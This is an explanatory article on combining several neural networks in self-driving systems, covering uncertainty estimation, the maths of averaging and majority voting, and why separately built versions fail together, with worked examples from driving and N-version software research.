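# Combining several neural networks for safer driving decisions

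## What an ensemble is and why a driving system might use one

An ensemble is a group of neural networks, called members, that do the same task, together with a rule for combining their outputs. In a self-driving car, the members might all take the same camera image and output the probability that it contains a stop sign. The car's software can average those probabilities or take a majority vote, using the output that more than half of the members chose. It can also compute the members' disagreement, which measures how much their outputs differ on that image. When disagreement is high, the software can switch to a fallback, a simpler or more cautious action such as slowing down.

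### The driving task and its outputs

Engineers have traditionally built driving software as a chain of modules. Perception turns raw data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a description of the scene. Prediction estimates how other road users will move over the next few seconds. Planning chooses a path for the car, and control converts that path into steering, throttle and braking. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), reports that each module has a clear objective and that failures are fairly easy to interpret, but that the design is weak where the modules meet. A perception module may do well on detection scores that bear little relation to good planning, and a planner may receive a delayed or simplified scene that lacks information the sensors captured.

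An end-to-end network joins these stages. It maps sensor data, the car's own state and the intended route to a driving action or a plan, and engineers train it for that final result. Early versions took a camera image and output a steering command. Most of the influential recent designs still contain recognisable stages. UniAD, a 2023 system that Guan and colleagues treat as a turning point, detects and tracks objects, maps the road and forecasts motion, but its designers organised all of these tasks around the plan. Faults in a unified network can be harder to trace, and training can produce a network whose output depends too little on the camera images and heavily on the car's own motion or route. A developer can use an ensemble with either design, by running several object detectors inside a modular chain or several complete end-to-end planners side by side.

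The outputs to be combined depend on the networks' task. A classifier outputs class probabilities. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), for example, several separately trained models each give a probability for a stop sign, and the method resets any value below 0.20 to zero. An object detector outputs boxes with a position, a size and a score, so the software must match boxes from different networks before combining them. A distance estimate can be a single number, but *SUPER-AD* (2025) describes a depth-estimation method that outputs a mean and a variance instead.

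Planners output trajectories, which are series of future positions, or a distribution over several possible trajectories. A plain average of trajectories can be dangerous. If one member steers left around a fallen branch and another steers right, the mean of the two paths runs into the branch. Guan and colleagues describe a related problem within a single network. In their example, a car turning across oncoming traffic may reasonably wait, creep forward or go, and training towards one recorded path tends to blend these options. Systems that learn by trial and reward may instead output action values, which estimate how much future reward each available action will bring.

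### Why one network can be confidently wrong

Most classifiers end with a softmax function, which rescales the network's raw scores so that they are positive and add up to one. A network with the classes car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian must therefore divide all of its probability among those four, even when the camera is pointing at an overturned caravan, which fits none of them. Training rewards correct outputs on the training examples but does little to constrain the outputs for very different inputs. Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, describes softmax values as uncalibrated confidence scores and reports that networks often give highly confident wrong answers on out-of-distribution inputs (those unlike the training data).

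On the road, such inputs usually come from distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in a network's training data and those in which it now operates. For a network trained on dry daytime roads, snow covering the lane markings is a distribution shift. A driving system can also cause the shift by its own actions. Human demonstrations mostly show a car in the middle of its lane. If a network trained on them lets the car drift towards the kerb, it receives views that are rare in its training data. Its next output is then less reliable, and the errors can compound until the car leaves its route or hits something.

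Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated detector gives a probability of 0.9 that a pedestrian is on the crossing, a pedestrian is there about nine times out of ten. If the true share is seven out of ten, the detector is overconfident. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) point out in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* that a network can be accurate and badly calibrated, or the reverse. For numerical outputs such as distance, one can check how often the true value falls inside the stated range. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a range of two standard deviations either side of the mean should contain the true value about 95% of the time. The width of the range matters too, since a sufficiently wide one will always contain the true value.

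Developers can correct poor calibration after training by using a set of held-back examples to adjust the network's outputs. The correction holds for data like those examples. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026), a paper on 3D object detection, describes how standard corrections break down under distribution shift because they apply the same adjustment to every input. Good calibration in ordinary conditions is therefore weak evidence of good calibration in snow.

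These numbers reflect two kinds of uncertainty, which call for different remedies. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, and more data could reduce it. For example, a network may be uncertain how a rider on an electric unicycle will move if its training recordings contain almost no such riders, and a few thousand more recordings of them would teach it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the situation itself. An oncoming driver who has not signalled may turn or go straight on, and more recordings of the same junction will only confirm that some drivers turn and others go straight.

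A single network can learn to output aleatoric uncertainty, for instance as the variance that accompanies a predicted distance. Epistemic uncertainty is harder to get from one network because it depends on what other networks that fit the training data equally well would have output. An ensemble provides a few of those other networks. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies this distinction to action values, using several output heads that each predict a whole distribution of future reward. It treats variation between heads as epistemic uncertainty and the spread within the predicted distributions for the selected action as aleatoric uncertainty.

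### How members come to differ

The members of an ensemble must differ, because identical networks give identical outputs. The simplest source of difference is the randomness in training. Training adjusts a network's weights step by step from random starting values, so networks trained separately reach different solutions. These solutions fit the training data about equally well but give different outputs on other inputs. A deep ensemble is a group of networks with the same design, trained separately in this way. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that varying the starting weights and the order of the training examples was enough for good results, and they recommended five members as a default.

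Another way is to vary the data. In bagging, a method from *Bagging Predictors* (Breiman, 1996), each member trains on its own resampled version of the training set, made by drawing *N* times at random from the *N* original examples and putting each one back after the draw. Some examples then appear several times and others not at all. Breiman found that this helps when small changes in the data cause large changes in the trained predictor, and can do slight harm when they do not. Deep networks are sensitive to such changes, but they usually benefit from more data, and each resampled set contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Bagging made the results worse in experiments by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, who then trained every member on the full set.

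Developers can also make the members different by design, which produces an N-version system. The name comes from software engineering, where separate versions of one program run together and a vote decides between their outputs. The members of a driving system might have different architectures, training data, or inputs, with one member working from cameras and another from lidar. If low sun washes out the camera image, the lidar member still has usable input. Developers hope that members with less in common will make fewer of the same errors, but greater difference doesn't always make up for weaker members. Breiman's later analysis of ensembles of decision trees, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recount, bounds the error in terms of the strength of the individual members and the correlation between them. Adding a weak camera network lowers the correlation but also introduces new errors.

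### Repeated samples and sensor fusion

Two other techniques are easily confused with ensembles. One draws many samples from a single network. Its best-known form, Monte Carlo dropout, is based on a training method called dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this after training, so fifty runs on the same image give fifty slightly different outputs, and their spread is used as a measure of uncertainty. A driving example of sampling from a single network is MapDiffusion, which, according to *SUPER-AD*, repeatedly predicts the map of the surrounding road and takes the variance across the predictions.

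Monte Carlo dropout needs only one training run, but all its samples come from one set of trained weights. In the 2016 experiments of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, networks trained on handwritten digits were shown images of letters. Monte Carlo dropout gave high confidence to some of the letters, whereas the deep ensemble's uncertainty rose much faster as members were added. A newer comparison is less favourable to ensembles. In *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, Chavare (2026) compared fifty samples from one dropout network with ten separately trained members in predicting how a steel bumper beam deforms in an impact. The dropout network's stated range contained the true displacement at every time step of all five test simulations. It took about 2.6 hours to train, while the ensemble took roughly ten hours on a faster processor. Chavare concludes that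 there is a trade-off between accuracy and calibration, and disputes that deep ensembles should be the default choice. Five simulations of one beam cannot settle the question for cars in traffic, but they are a reason to test both methods on the task at hand.

A network with one shared body and several output heads, like the action-value system above, is between the two. It needs much less computation than a full ensemble, but an error in the shared body affects every head.

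Sensor fusion, the other related technique, combines inputs. TransFuser, a 2021 driving network, merges camera and lidar data internally and outputs a single plan. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) describes a network that also estimates how reliable the data are before merging them, so that a degraded sensor does less damage. Such a network can use clues that appear only when both sensors' data are considered together, but it still has only one output and nothing to compare it with. An N-version system with a camera member and a lidar member loses some of those clues but keeps two separate outputs until the last step.

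### From lower error to a warning

The idea is older than modern driving networks. Hansen and Salamon (1990), in *Neural Network Ensembles*, showed that ensembles of similar networks could reduce the error that remained after careful tuning of a single one. Breiman's bagging is a more general procedure that averages numerical predictions and chooses classes by plurality vote, in which the class with the most votes wins even if it has fewer than half. In his tests with decision trees, bagging cut misclassification rates by between 6% and 77%, depending on the data. Both methods were meant to improve the output. Deep ensembles also use the differences between members to estimate uncertainty, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues believed they were the first to investigate how useful ensembles of neural networks are for this purpose.

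In their tests on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, one network chose the wrong class for 22.2% of the test images. Averaging the predictions of five members lowered the error to 19.1%, and averaging ten lowered it to 18.7%, so most of the gain came from the first five. This matters in a car because each extra member uses computing power and may delay the decision. *Mimir* (2025), a planning system that estimates uncertainty by other means, gives the resources needed to train and deploy several models as the main objection to ensembles of planners.

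Low confidence from an ensemble can serve as a warning. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues accepted an output only when the ensemble's confidence exceeded a threshold, and proposed that a system pass the remaining cases to a person or a simpler model. On a mixture of digits and unfamiliar letters, a deep ensemble's high-confidence outputs were correct far more often than those of Monte Carlo dropout. Researchers have similarly used ensembles of driving planners to detect distribution shift and help the car recover from it.

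A driving system cannot set a hard case aside, as a photograph classifier can, because the car keeps moving while the system decides. The value of a warning therefore depends on the action that follows, and some warnings need no action. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) proposes judging uncertainty by whether resolving it would change the plan. For example, the car can carry on if the members disagree about whether an object well off the road is a bin or a post. It may have to brake if they disagree about whether the lane ahead is clear, although an unnecessary stop on a busy motorway is also a hazard. Agreement does not prove that the lane is clear, because several members can make the same error on the same input. In such a shared failure, the combined output can be wrong while disagreement stays low.

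## The theory of averaging and voting

Suppose three networks estimate the distance to a stopped lorry 40 metres ahead as 37, 40 and 46 metres. The average estimate is 41 metres, which has a squared error of 1. The individual networks' squared errors are 9, 0 and 36, with a mean of 15. The average does much better than the typical network because one estimate was too low and another was too high.

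Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived the exact size of this gain. Let y be the true value, fᵢ the estimate of member i, and a the average of all the estimates. Each member's error splits into two parts:

fᵢ − y = (fᵢ − a) + (a − y)

Squaring both sides and averaging over the members gives the mean of (fᵢ − a)², plus (a − y)², plus twice (a − y) times the mean of (fᵢ − a). That last mean is zero, because deviations from an average cancel. Rearranging what remains gives

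(a − y)² = mean of (fᵢ − y)² − mean of (fᵢ − a)²

The squared error of the average is therefore the mean squared error of the members minus their spread. For the lorry, the spread is (16 + 1 + 25)/3 = 14, and 15 − 14 = 1. The spread cannot be negative, so the squared error of the average is never larger than the members' mean squared error. It can be larger than the best member's, as it is here, but the software cannot identify the best member on the road. The identity also holds for weighted averages, as *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) proves, provided that the weights are non-negative and add up to one. Krogh and Vedelsby found that the best weight for a member can be zero if that member is very inaccurate or very similar to the others.

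The spread does not depend on y, so a car can calculate it without knowing the true distance. A large spread guarantees a large mean squared error among the members, but a small spread does not guarantee a small error. If the three estimates for the same lorry had been 47, 48 and 49 metres, the spread would have been only 0.67, but the squared error of the average would have been 64. A car relying on that average would treat the lorry as eight metres further away than it is.

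Making the members disagree more helps only if their spread grows by more than their mean error. Krogh and Vedelsby tried to increase the spread by withholding a different 40 of 200 training examples from each of five small networks. The ensemble was about as accurate as one whose members had trained on everything, though the result varied with the experimental set-up. A later method, negative correlation learning, builds the trade-off into training by rewarding each member for differing from the average as well as for being accurate. *Diversity and degrees of freedom in regression ensembles* (2018) presents the averaging identity as the motivation for this method.

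### Why more members stop helping

The identity applies to one input at a time. To decide how many members to train, a developer needs to know how the average performs over many inputs. Suppose that each of M members has errors with a mean of zero and a variance of σ², and that the errors of every pair have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the sum of the M errors consists of M variances, each σ², and M(M − 1) covariances, each ρσ². Dividing by M² gives the variance of the average:

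σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

With ρ = 0.6 and five members, the variance of the average is 0.68σ². With ten members it is 0.64σ², and adding more can never bring it below 0.6σ². If one member's typical error is 2 metres, averaging five members reduces it to about 1.65 metres, and averaging more cannot reduce it below about 1.55 metres. The table gives the variance of the average as a fraction of a single member's variance.

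| Correlation ρ | 2 members | 5 members | 10 members | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

Two members with a correlation of 0.3 do slightly better than five with a correlation of 0.6, and they need less than half the computing power. The formula also helps explain why the first five members produced most of the gain in Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' ImageNet tests, but it is only a rough guide there because those tests measured classification errors.

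The assumption that errors have a mean of zero matters because if all the members overestimate distances by 3 metres, so does their average. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) shows that the averaging identity is equivalent to the bias-variance decomposition, a standard result in statistics that separates a predictor's systematic error (its bias) from the error that changes between training runs (its variance). Averaging reduces the variance without changing the bias.

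The correlation ρ between members' errors can change with driving conditions. Members whose errors are only weakly correlated on clear days may all overestimate distances in fog, so a value of ρ measured on ordinary recordings may not hold in other conditions.

### Averaging probabilities

Developers often score probabilities with log loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a network gave to the correct answer. A probability of 0.9 for the correct answer gives a loss of 0.11, while a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30, so confident mistakes increase the loss sharply. Suppose that a pedestrian is on the crossing and three networks give this a probability of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. Their mean log loss is 0.97, but their average probability of 0.53 has a log loss of 0.63.

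The log loss of the averaged probability is never higher than the average of the members' separate log losses. This follows from Jensen's inequality, which applies because the graph of the negative logarithm curves upwards, so a straight line joining two points on it lies above the curve. The two losses are equal only when every member gives the correct answer the same probability. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) applies Krogh and Vedelsby's identity to forecasts of yes-or-no questions, and notes that other researchers have extended it from squared error to a wider family of measures that includes log loss.

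A lower loss does not ensure a better decision. If the car brakes at a probability of 0.6 or more, two of the three outputs above reach that threshold, but the average of all three, 0.53, does not.

### When the average of two plans is unsafe

Squared error and log loss are convex, meaning the loss at the average of two outputs is never higher than the average of their losses. The loss for a driving plan is often not convex. In the earlier example, two paths around a fallen branch are each safe, but their average runs into the branch.

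Squared error can hide this failure. Suppose that one plan passes 2 metres to the left of the branch and the other 2 metres to the right. If the human driver in the recording passed 2 metres to the left, the two plans have squared errors of 0 and 16, with a mean of 8. The average plan heads straight for the branch, but its squared error is only 4. This is lower than the mean error of the two plans, as the identity implies, because squared error measures only the distance from the human's path and ignores the branch.

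Averaging speeds can cause the same problem. A car joining a motorway next to a lorry can speed up and go in front or slow down and go behind. The average of those plans keeps the car alongside the lorry until the slip road ends.

Planners can avoid the problem by choosing one complete plan. The software might group the plans by the side on which they pass the obstacle, pick the group with the most support, and average only within that group. It could also score every plan with every member and choose the plan whose worst score is best. Either way, the car passes the obstacle clearly on one side.

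### Majority votes

When the networks output choices, such as whether to brake, the natural way to combine them is a vote. The Marquis de Condorcet published the basic theorem on voting in 1785. It assumes that an odd number of voters choose between a right and a wrong option, each independently and with the same probability r of being right. If r is more than one half, adding voters makes a correct majority more likely, and the probability of one approaches 1 as the group grows. If r is less than one half, adding voters makes a correct majority less likely, so a single voter does best.

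To see why, suppose two voters join an odd-sized group. They can change the result only if the existing margin is one vote and both of them join the losing side. This can either correct a wrong majority or overturn a right one. Multiplying out the probabilities shows that the ratio of corrections to new mistakes is r to 1 − r. With r = 0.8, there are four corrections for every new mistake.

For three members that each fail with probability p, a majority vote fails when two or three of them do. Exactly two can fail in three ways, each with probability p²(1 − p), and all three fail with probability p³. The total is

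3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

If p is 1%, the vote fails about 0.03% of the time, or roughly once in 3,400 cases, compared with once in 100 for a single member.

That figure depends on the members failing independently. Suppose instead that a tenth of each member's failures come from a cause that affects all three, such as a type of vehicle missing from their shared training data. All three then fail together in 0.1% of cases, and voting cannot help. The remaining failures add about 0.02%, so the vote fails about 0.12% of the time, four times as often as under independence. Adding members would barely help, because a hundred members with this weakness would still fail together in 0.1% of cases.

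Voting also lacks the guarantee that averaging has for squared error. A vote can be wrong more often than its average member, as *Diversity and degrees of freedom in regression ensembles* points out. For example, suppose three classifiers each get 20 out of 100 images wrong, and whenever one gets an image wrong, exactly one other does too. The 60 errors then fall on 30 images, and the vote gets all 30 wrong.

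When there are more than two options, it matters whether the members make the same mistake. If a cyclist is ahead and two members output "pedestrian", the vote is wrong. If one outputs "pedestrian" and another "post", there is no majority, and the car can treat the split as a warning.

### Choosing a rule for braking

Instead of following the majority, the car could brake when any one member detects an obstacle, or only when all of them do. Suppose each of three independent members misses 1% of real obstacles and reports an obstacle in 1% of clear scenes.

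| The car brakes if | Real obstacles missed | Needless stops in clear scenes |
|---|---|---|
| any one member detects an obstacle | 0.0001% | 2.97% |
| at least two do | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| all three do | 2.97% | 0.0001% |

The best rule depends on how common obstacles are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose one scene in a thousand contains an obstacle. The any-one rule then minimizes expected harm only if missing an obstacle is more than about 99,000 times as harmful as a needless stop, and the unanimous rule does so only if missing an obstacle is less than about ten times as harmful. Between those limits, the majority rule is best.

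A missed obstacle is usually much more serious than a needless stop. Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles*, argues that false alarms make a ride uncomfortable but do not cause crashes as long as other drivers keep a safe distance. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, used recordings from German motorways to study how closely drivers follow one another. They found that a false alarm had noticeable consequences only if it lasted more than a second and caused sustained emergency braking. At 130 km/h, a one-second false alarm could lead to a severe collision only if the car behind was less than 20 metres away. They therefore left false alarms out of their main analysis. Their results cover cars following one another on motorways and may not apply to city streets.

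False alarms still limit how cautious the rule can be. If the software made ten decisions a second and its errors in successive images were independent, the any-one rule in the table would produce a needless braking command every three or four seconds. Developers can require an alarm to persist over several images before the car brakes hard, but then the car also reacts later to real obstacles.

Shared failures also weaken the any-one rule the most. If a tenth of each member's misses are common to all three, the rule misses 0.1% of obstacles instead of 0.0001%. The majority rule misses about 0.12%, only slightly more. If the members share false alarms to the same extent, the majority rule makes needless stops in about 0.12% of clear scenes and the any-one rule in about 2.8%. A developer who chose the any-one rule based on the figures in the table would therefore get many more needless stops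 and very little added safety.

### Why separately built versions fail together

Engineers first studied this problem in detail in N-version software. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA report (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), explains why programs written by separate teams can fail together even if the teams never communicate.

Imagine all the programs that teams might write for one specification, and let θ(x) be the proportion of them that fail on input x. If someone picks two of these programs at random, the probability that both fail on x is θ(x)². The overall probability that both fail is the average of θ(x)² across all inputs. For any varying quantity, the average of the squares equals the square of the average plus the variance. If p is the average failure rate, then

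P(both fail) = p² + variance of θ

Assuming that failures are independent gives a joint failure probability of just p², which is correct only if every input is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee give the example of two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 rather than 0.25, because the same condition favours tails for both.

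The effect can be much larger on the road. Suppose that each member of an ensemble fails in 0.2% of clear scenes and 40% of foggy ones, and that 2% of scenes are foggy. Each member therefore fails in about 1% of all scenes. Even if the members fail independently within each type of weather, a two-out-of-three vote fails in about 35% of foggy scenes and 0.7% of all scenes. If they failed independently across all scenes, the vote would fail in only about 0.03%.

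Eckhardt and Lee's model fits a deep ensemble closely. The population is all the networks that one training procedure could produce from different random starting weights, and the ensemble's members are independent draws from it. They still fail together on inputs that are difficult for most networks in the population.

Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of θ, so they calculated results for several assumed distributions. In one, about 99% of inputs caused no program to fail, and the average failure rate was 2 in 10,000. Voting among five programs reduced that rate by a factor of about a hundred, but if the programs had failed independently, the factor would have been more than a hundred thousand. Getting the rate below one in a billion took 17 programs, instead of the five needed under independence.

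Adding programs can also make a vote worse. When more than half of the population of programs fails on an input, a larger vote is more likely to be wrong, as Condorcet's theorem implies. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, seven programs were better than either fewer or more. In another, either none or 60% of the population failed on each input, and a single program was better than any vote. They also proved that voting does not increase the average failure rate if no more than half of the population fails on any input. For driving networks, the worrying inputs are therefore the ones that most networks get wrong, even if they are rare.

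### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, directly tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs to the same specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to analyse radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After a program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran it on a million random inputs and compared its results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

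The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was correct on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 126 joint failures, based on the test statistic that Knight and Leveson report. They rejected the assumption of independence with more than 99% confidence.

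Some of the faults came from similar misunderstandings. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically sound but fails in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. This omission caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every input where the second did. Programs from different universities also failed on the same inputs, and the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as others.

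The experiment was limited by its short programs, between 327 and 1,004 lines, and by the fact that most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson also counted a failure if any of 241 results was wrong, including intermediate ones, so a joint failure did not always mean a wrong launch decision. They concluded that voting may be less reliable than it would be if programs failed independently, but they did not claim that it was useless.

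Shared mistakes also weaken systems that compare two programs without voting. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, in which two programs controlled the slats and flaps and the system disconnected if their outputs stayed too far apart. A railway system around Gothenburg switched signals to red when its two programs disagreed. Both designs need a safe action to fall back on, and neither can react if the programs make the same mistake at the same time. Some engineers had also proposed treating agreement between two programs as proof that both were correct, which would let them run many tests without working out the right answers but could not reveal a shared mistake.

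Programs written by language models also don't fail independently. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested programs from twelve models on 224 problems. Voting among five versions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. That share fell below 30% when all the versions came from one model.

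### Forcing members to differ

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all versions came from the same population. In *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* (1989), Littlewood and Miller considered versions that developers build by deliberately different methods. Each method then has its own pattern of difficulty, θ₁(x) for the first and θ₂(x) for the second. The probability that one version from each method fails is

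P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when one method does well where the other does badly, and the two versions then fail together less often than independent versions would.

Suppose that half of all scenes have low sun and half have heavy spray. A camera network fails in 1.8% of the low-sun scenes and 0.2% of the spray scenes, and a radar network has the opposite pattern. Each fails in 1% of scenes overall. If failures are independent within each condition, two such camera networks fail together in 0.0164% of scenes, while a camera network and a radar network fail together in 0.0036%. The rate would be 0.01% if failures were fully independent.

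This is the strongest theoretical argument for N-version systems in driving, but members that differ in design may still do poorly on the same inputs. For example, two networks with different architectures may be equally poor at recognising an unusual trailer if they trained on the same recordings. Researchers can check for this by measuring how much two detectors' errors overlap, and the overlap on difficult inputs matters more than how much the designs differ.

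### Using a vote to reduce testing

A safety argument from the driving-technology company Mobileye depends heavily on how often different sensing systems fail together. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) put the fatality rate for human driving at about one death per million hours. They argued that society would expect self-driving cars to be a thousand times safer, and set a target of one dangerous sensing error per billion hours.

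Testing a system directly against that target would take more than a billion hours. A system that fails once in a billion hours on average has a 37% chance of running that long without failing, so even a clean record of that length would be weak evidence. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues compare the task to recording 3.3 million cars for a year.

They proposed to use three sensing subsystems, each engineered separately and based on a different technology. Each subsystem judges whether the situation is dangerous, and the majority decides. (Mobileye's later Primary-Guardian-Fallback rule gives three subsystems different roles instead of equal votes.) The vote can miss a real danger or react to a "ghost", a danger that does not exist. For each type of error, the argument assumes that any two subsystems satisfy

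P(both fail) ≤ c × P(first fails) × P(second fails)

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use the term one-sided approximate independence for two subsystems that fail together at most c times as often as independent ones would. A value of c = 1 therefore allows no more joint failures than independence would, and c = 5 allows up to five times as many.

Suppose each subsystem misses a danger with probability at most p per hour. The vote misses it only if at least two subsystems do. There are three pairs, and each pair fails together with probability at most cp², so the vote fails with probability at most 3cp². The same bound applies to ghosts, so the probability of either type of error is at most 6cp².

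If c = 1, the target requires each subsystem to make each type of error no more than about once in 77,000 hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that developers could test the subsystems separately on roughly 100,000 hours of recordings, about one ten-thousandth of what they would otherwise need. Weast, who worked at Intel, makes a simpler version of the argument with a camera subsystem and a radar-lidar subsystem. If each fails once in 10,000 hours and their failures are independent, both fail together about once in 100 million hours. That calculation covers only cases in which both fail. If either subsystem can make the car brake, the system also has nearly twice as many false alarms as a single subsystem.

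At first sight, the saving in testing hours remains large even when c is fairly high. The required testing grows with the square root of c, so c = 100 increases the 77,000 hours to about 775,000, and c = 10,000 increases them to about 7.7 million, both far below a billion.

c can become very large when failures are rare. If a fixed share s of each subsystem's failures also affects another subsystem, the two fail together with probability sp, and c must be at least s/p. If a tenth of failures are shared, c is about 10 when p = 1%, but about 7,700 when each subsystem fails once per 77,000 hours. If those shared failures affect all three subsystems, the vote fails at more than a thousand times the target rate. To meet the target, each subsystem would have to fail no more than about once in 200 million hours for each type of error, and the saving in test hours would shrink from ten-thousandfold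 to about fivefold. If all failures were shared, there would be no saving. For c to equal 1 at the original failure rate, only about one in every 77,000 of a subsystem's failures could coincide with a failure of any particular other subsystem.

Ordinary testing cannot establish that. With c = 1, a given pair of subsystems would fail together about once in six billion hours. A 100,000-hour test would almost certainly contain no joint failure, even if c were 1,000. Testing the subsystems separately can show that p is small, but it does not measure c. Measuring c directly on ordinary driving would take billions of hours, which the argument was meant to avoid.

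Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue from the physics of the sensors and do not report a measured value of c. Radar works well in bad weather but can react to irrelevant metal objects, while cameras have trouble with bad weather but not with metal. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but the camera is more likely to miss an object and the lidar is more likely to detect one that isn't there, and the researchers treat those errors separately. These are good reasons to expect a smaller c than three camera networks would have, but they don't cover causes beyond the sensors, such as an error in a shared map, training labels that repeat the same mistake, or an object that is unfamiliar to every subsystem.

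A more practical way to estimate joint failures is to record many hours in conditions where they are likely, such as fog, low sun and heavy spray. Developers can then count how often two subsystems fail together in each condition and weight the results by how common that condition is on the road. This applies Eckhardt and Lee's calculation to measured data, and takes far fewer hours than waiting for joint failures in ordinary traffic. It covers only the difficult conditions that developers have thought of and managed to record.

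## How disagreement between members is measured and interpreted

The spread in Krogh and Vedelsby's identity does not include the variance that many networks output with each estimate. A car that relies on a distance estimate combined from several networks needs a total variance that includes both the spread and the networks' own variances.

### Distances and other numbers

Suppose that member i outputs a distance μᵢ with a variance σᵢ². Developers usually treat the ensemble as a mixture, which amounts to picking a member at random and then drawing a distance from that member's distribution. The average squared distance for member i is its variance plus the square of its mean, or σᵢ² + μᵢ². Averaging this over the members and subtracting the square of the overall mean μ gives

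total variance = mean of σᵢ² + (mean of μᵢ² − μ²)

The term in brackets is the variance of the members' means, which is Krogh and Vedelsby's spread. *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and trajectory optimisation* (2025) applies this formula to forecasts of pedestrians' paths. It treats the mean of the members' variances as aleatoric uncertainty and the variance of their means as epistemic uncertainty.

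If five members estimate the headway, the gap to the vehicle in front, as 40, 41, 39, 40 and 25 metres, each with a standard deviation of 2 metres, their mean estimate is 37 metres. The members' variances average 4 and the variance between their estimates is 36.4, so the total variance is 40.4 and the standard deviation is about 6.4 metres. Without the fifth member, the mean would be 40 metres and the standard deviation about 2.1 metres.

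The median of the five estimates is 40 metres, because the fifth member's extreme value barely affects it. This helps if the fifth member is faulty, but if the other four have missed a motorcycle 25 metres ahead, the median discards the only correct estimate. The five numbers are the same in both cases, so software that uses the median should still treat the large standard deviation as a warning.

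A car can also respond to the variance without raising an alarm. *Autonomous Driving With Perception Uncertainties* (Li, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) describes a cruise control that estimates headway with several networks of different architectures. It plans the car's speed so that the headway exceeds a required gap with a chosen probability. If that probability is 95% and the headway follows a normal distribution, the estimate must exceed the required gap by 1.64 standard deviations. A standard deviation of 2.1 metres therefore requires a margin of 3.5 metres, and one of 6.4 metres requires 10.5 metres. As a result, the car drops back when the members disagree.

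The calculation replaces the mixture with a single normal distribution, which is a poor fit when one member is far from the rest. In the example, the chance of a headway below 26.5 metres is 5% under the normal distribution but about 16% under the mixture, because a fifth of the mixture's probability lies around 25 metres. A margin based on the total variance can therefore be too small when one member has detected something the others missed.

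### Class probabilities

For classes, the usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. If a network gives class k the probability pₖ, its entropy is the sum of −pₖ ln pₖ over all the classes, in units called nats. With two classes, entropy is zero when one of them has all the probability and reaches its maximum of 0.69 when each has half. The entropy of an ensemble's average output splits into two parts:

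entropy of the average = mean entropy of the members + mutual information

Mutual information is the average divergence of the members' probabilities from the ensemble's average. It is zero when all the members output the same probabilities. Many researchers treat the members' mean entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information as epistemic uncertainty. The table gives both values for three ensembles that each estimate the probability that a pedestrian is on a crossing.

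| Members' probabilities | Average | Entropy of the average | Mean entropy of members | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.51 |

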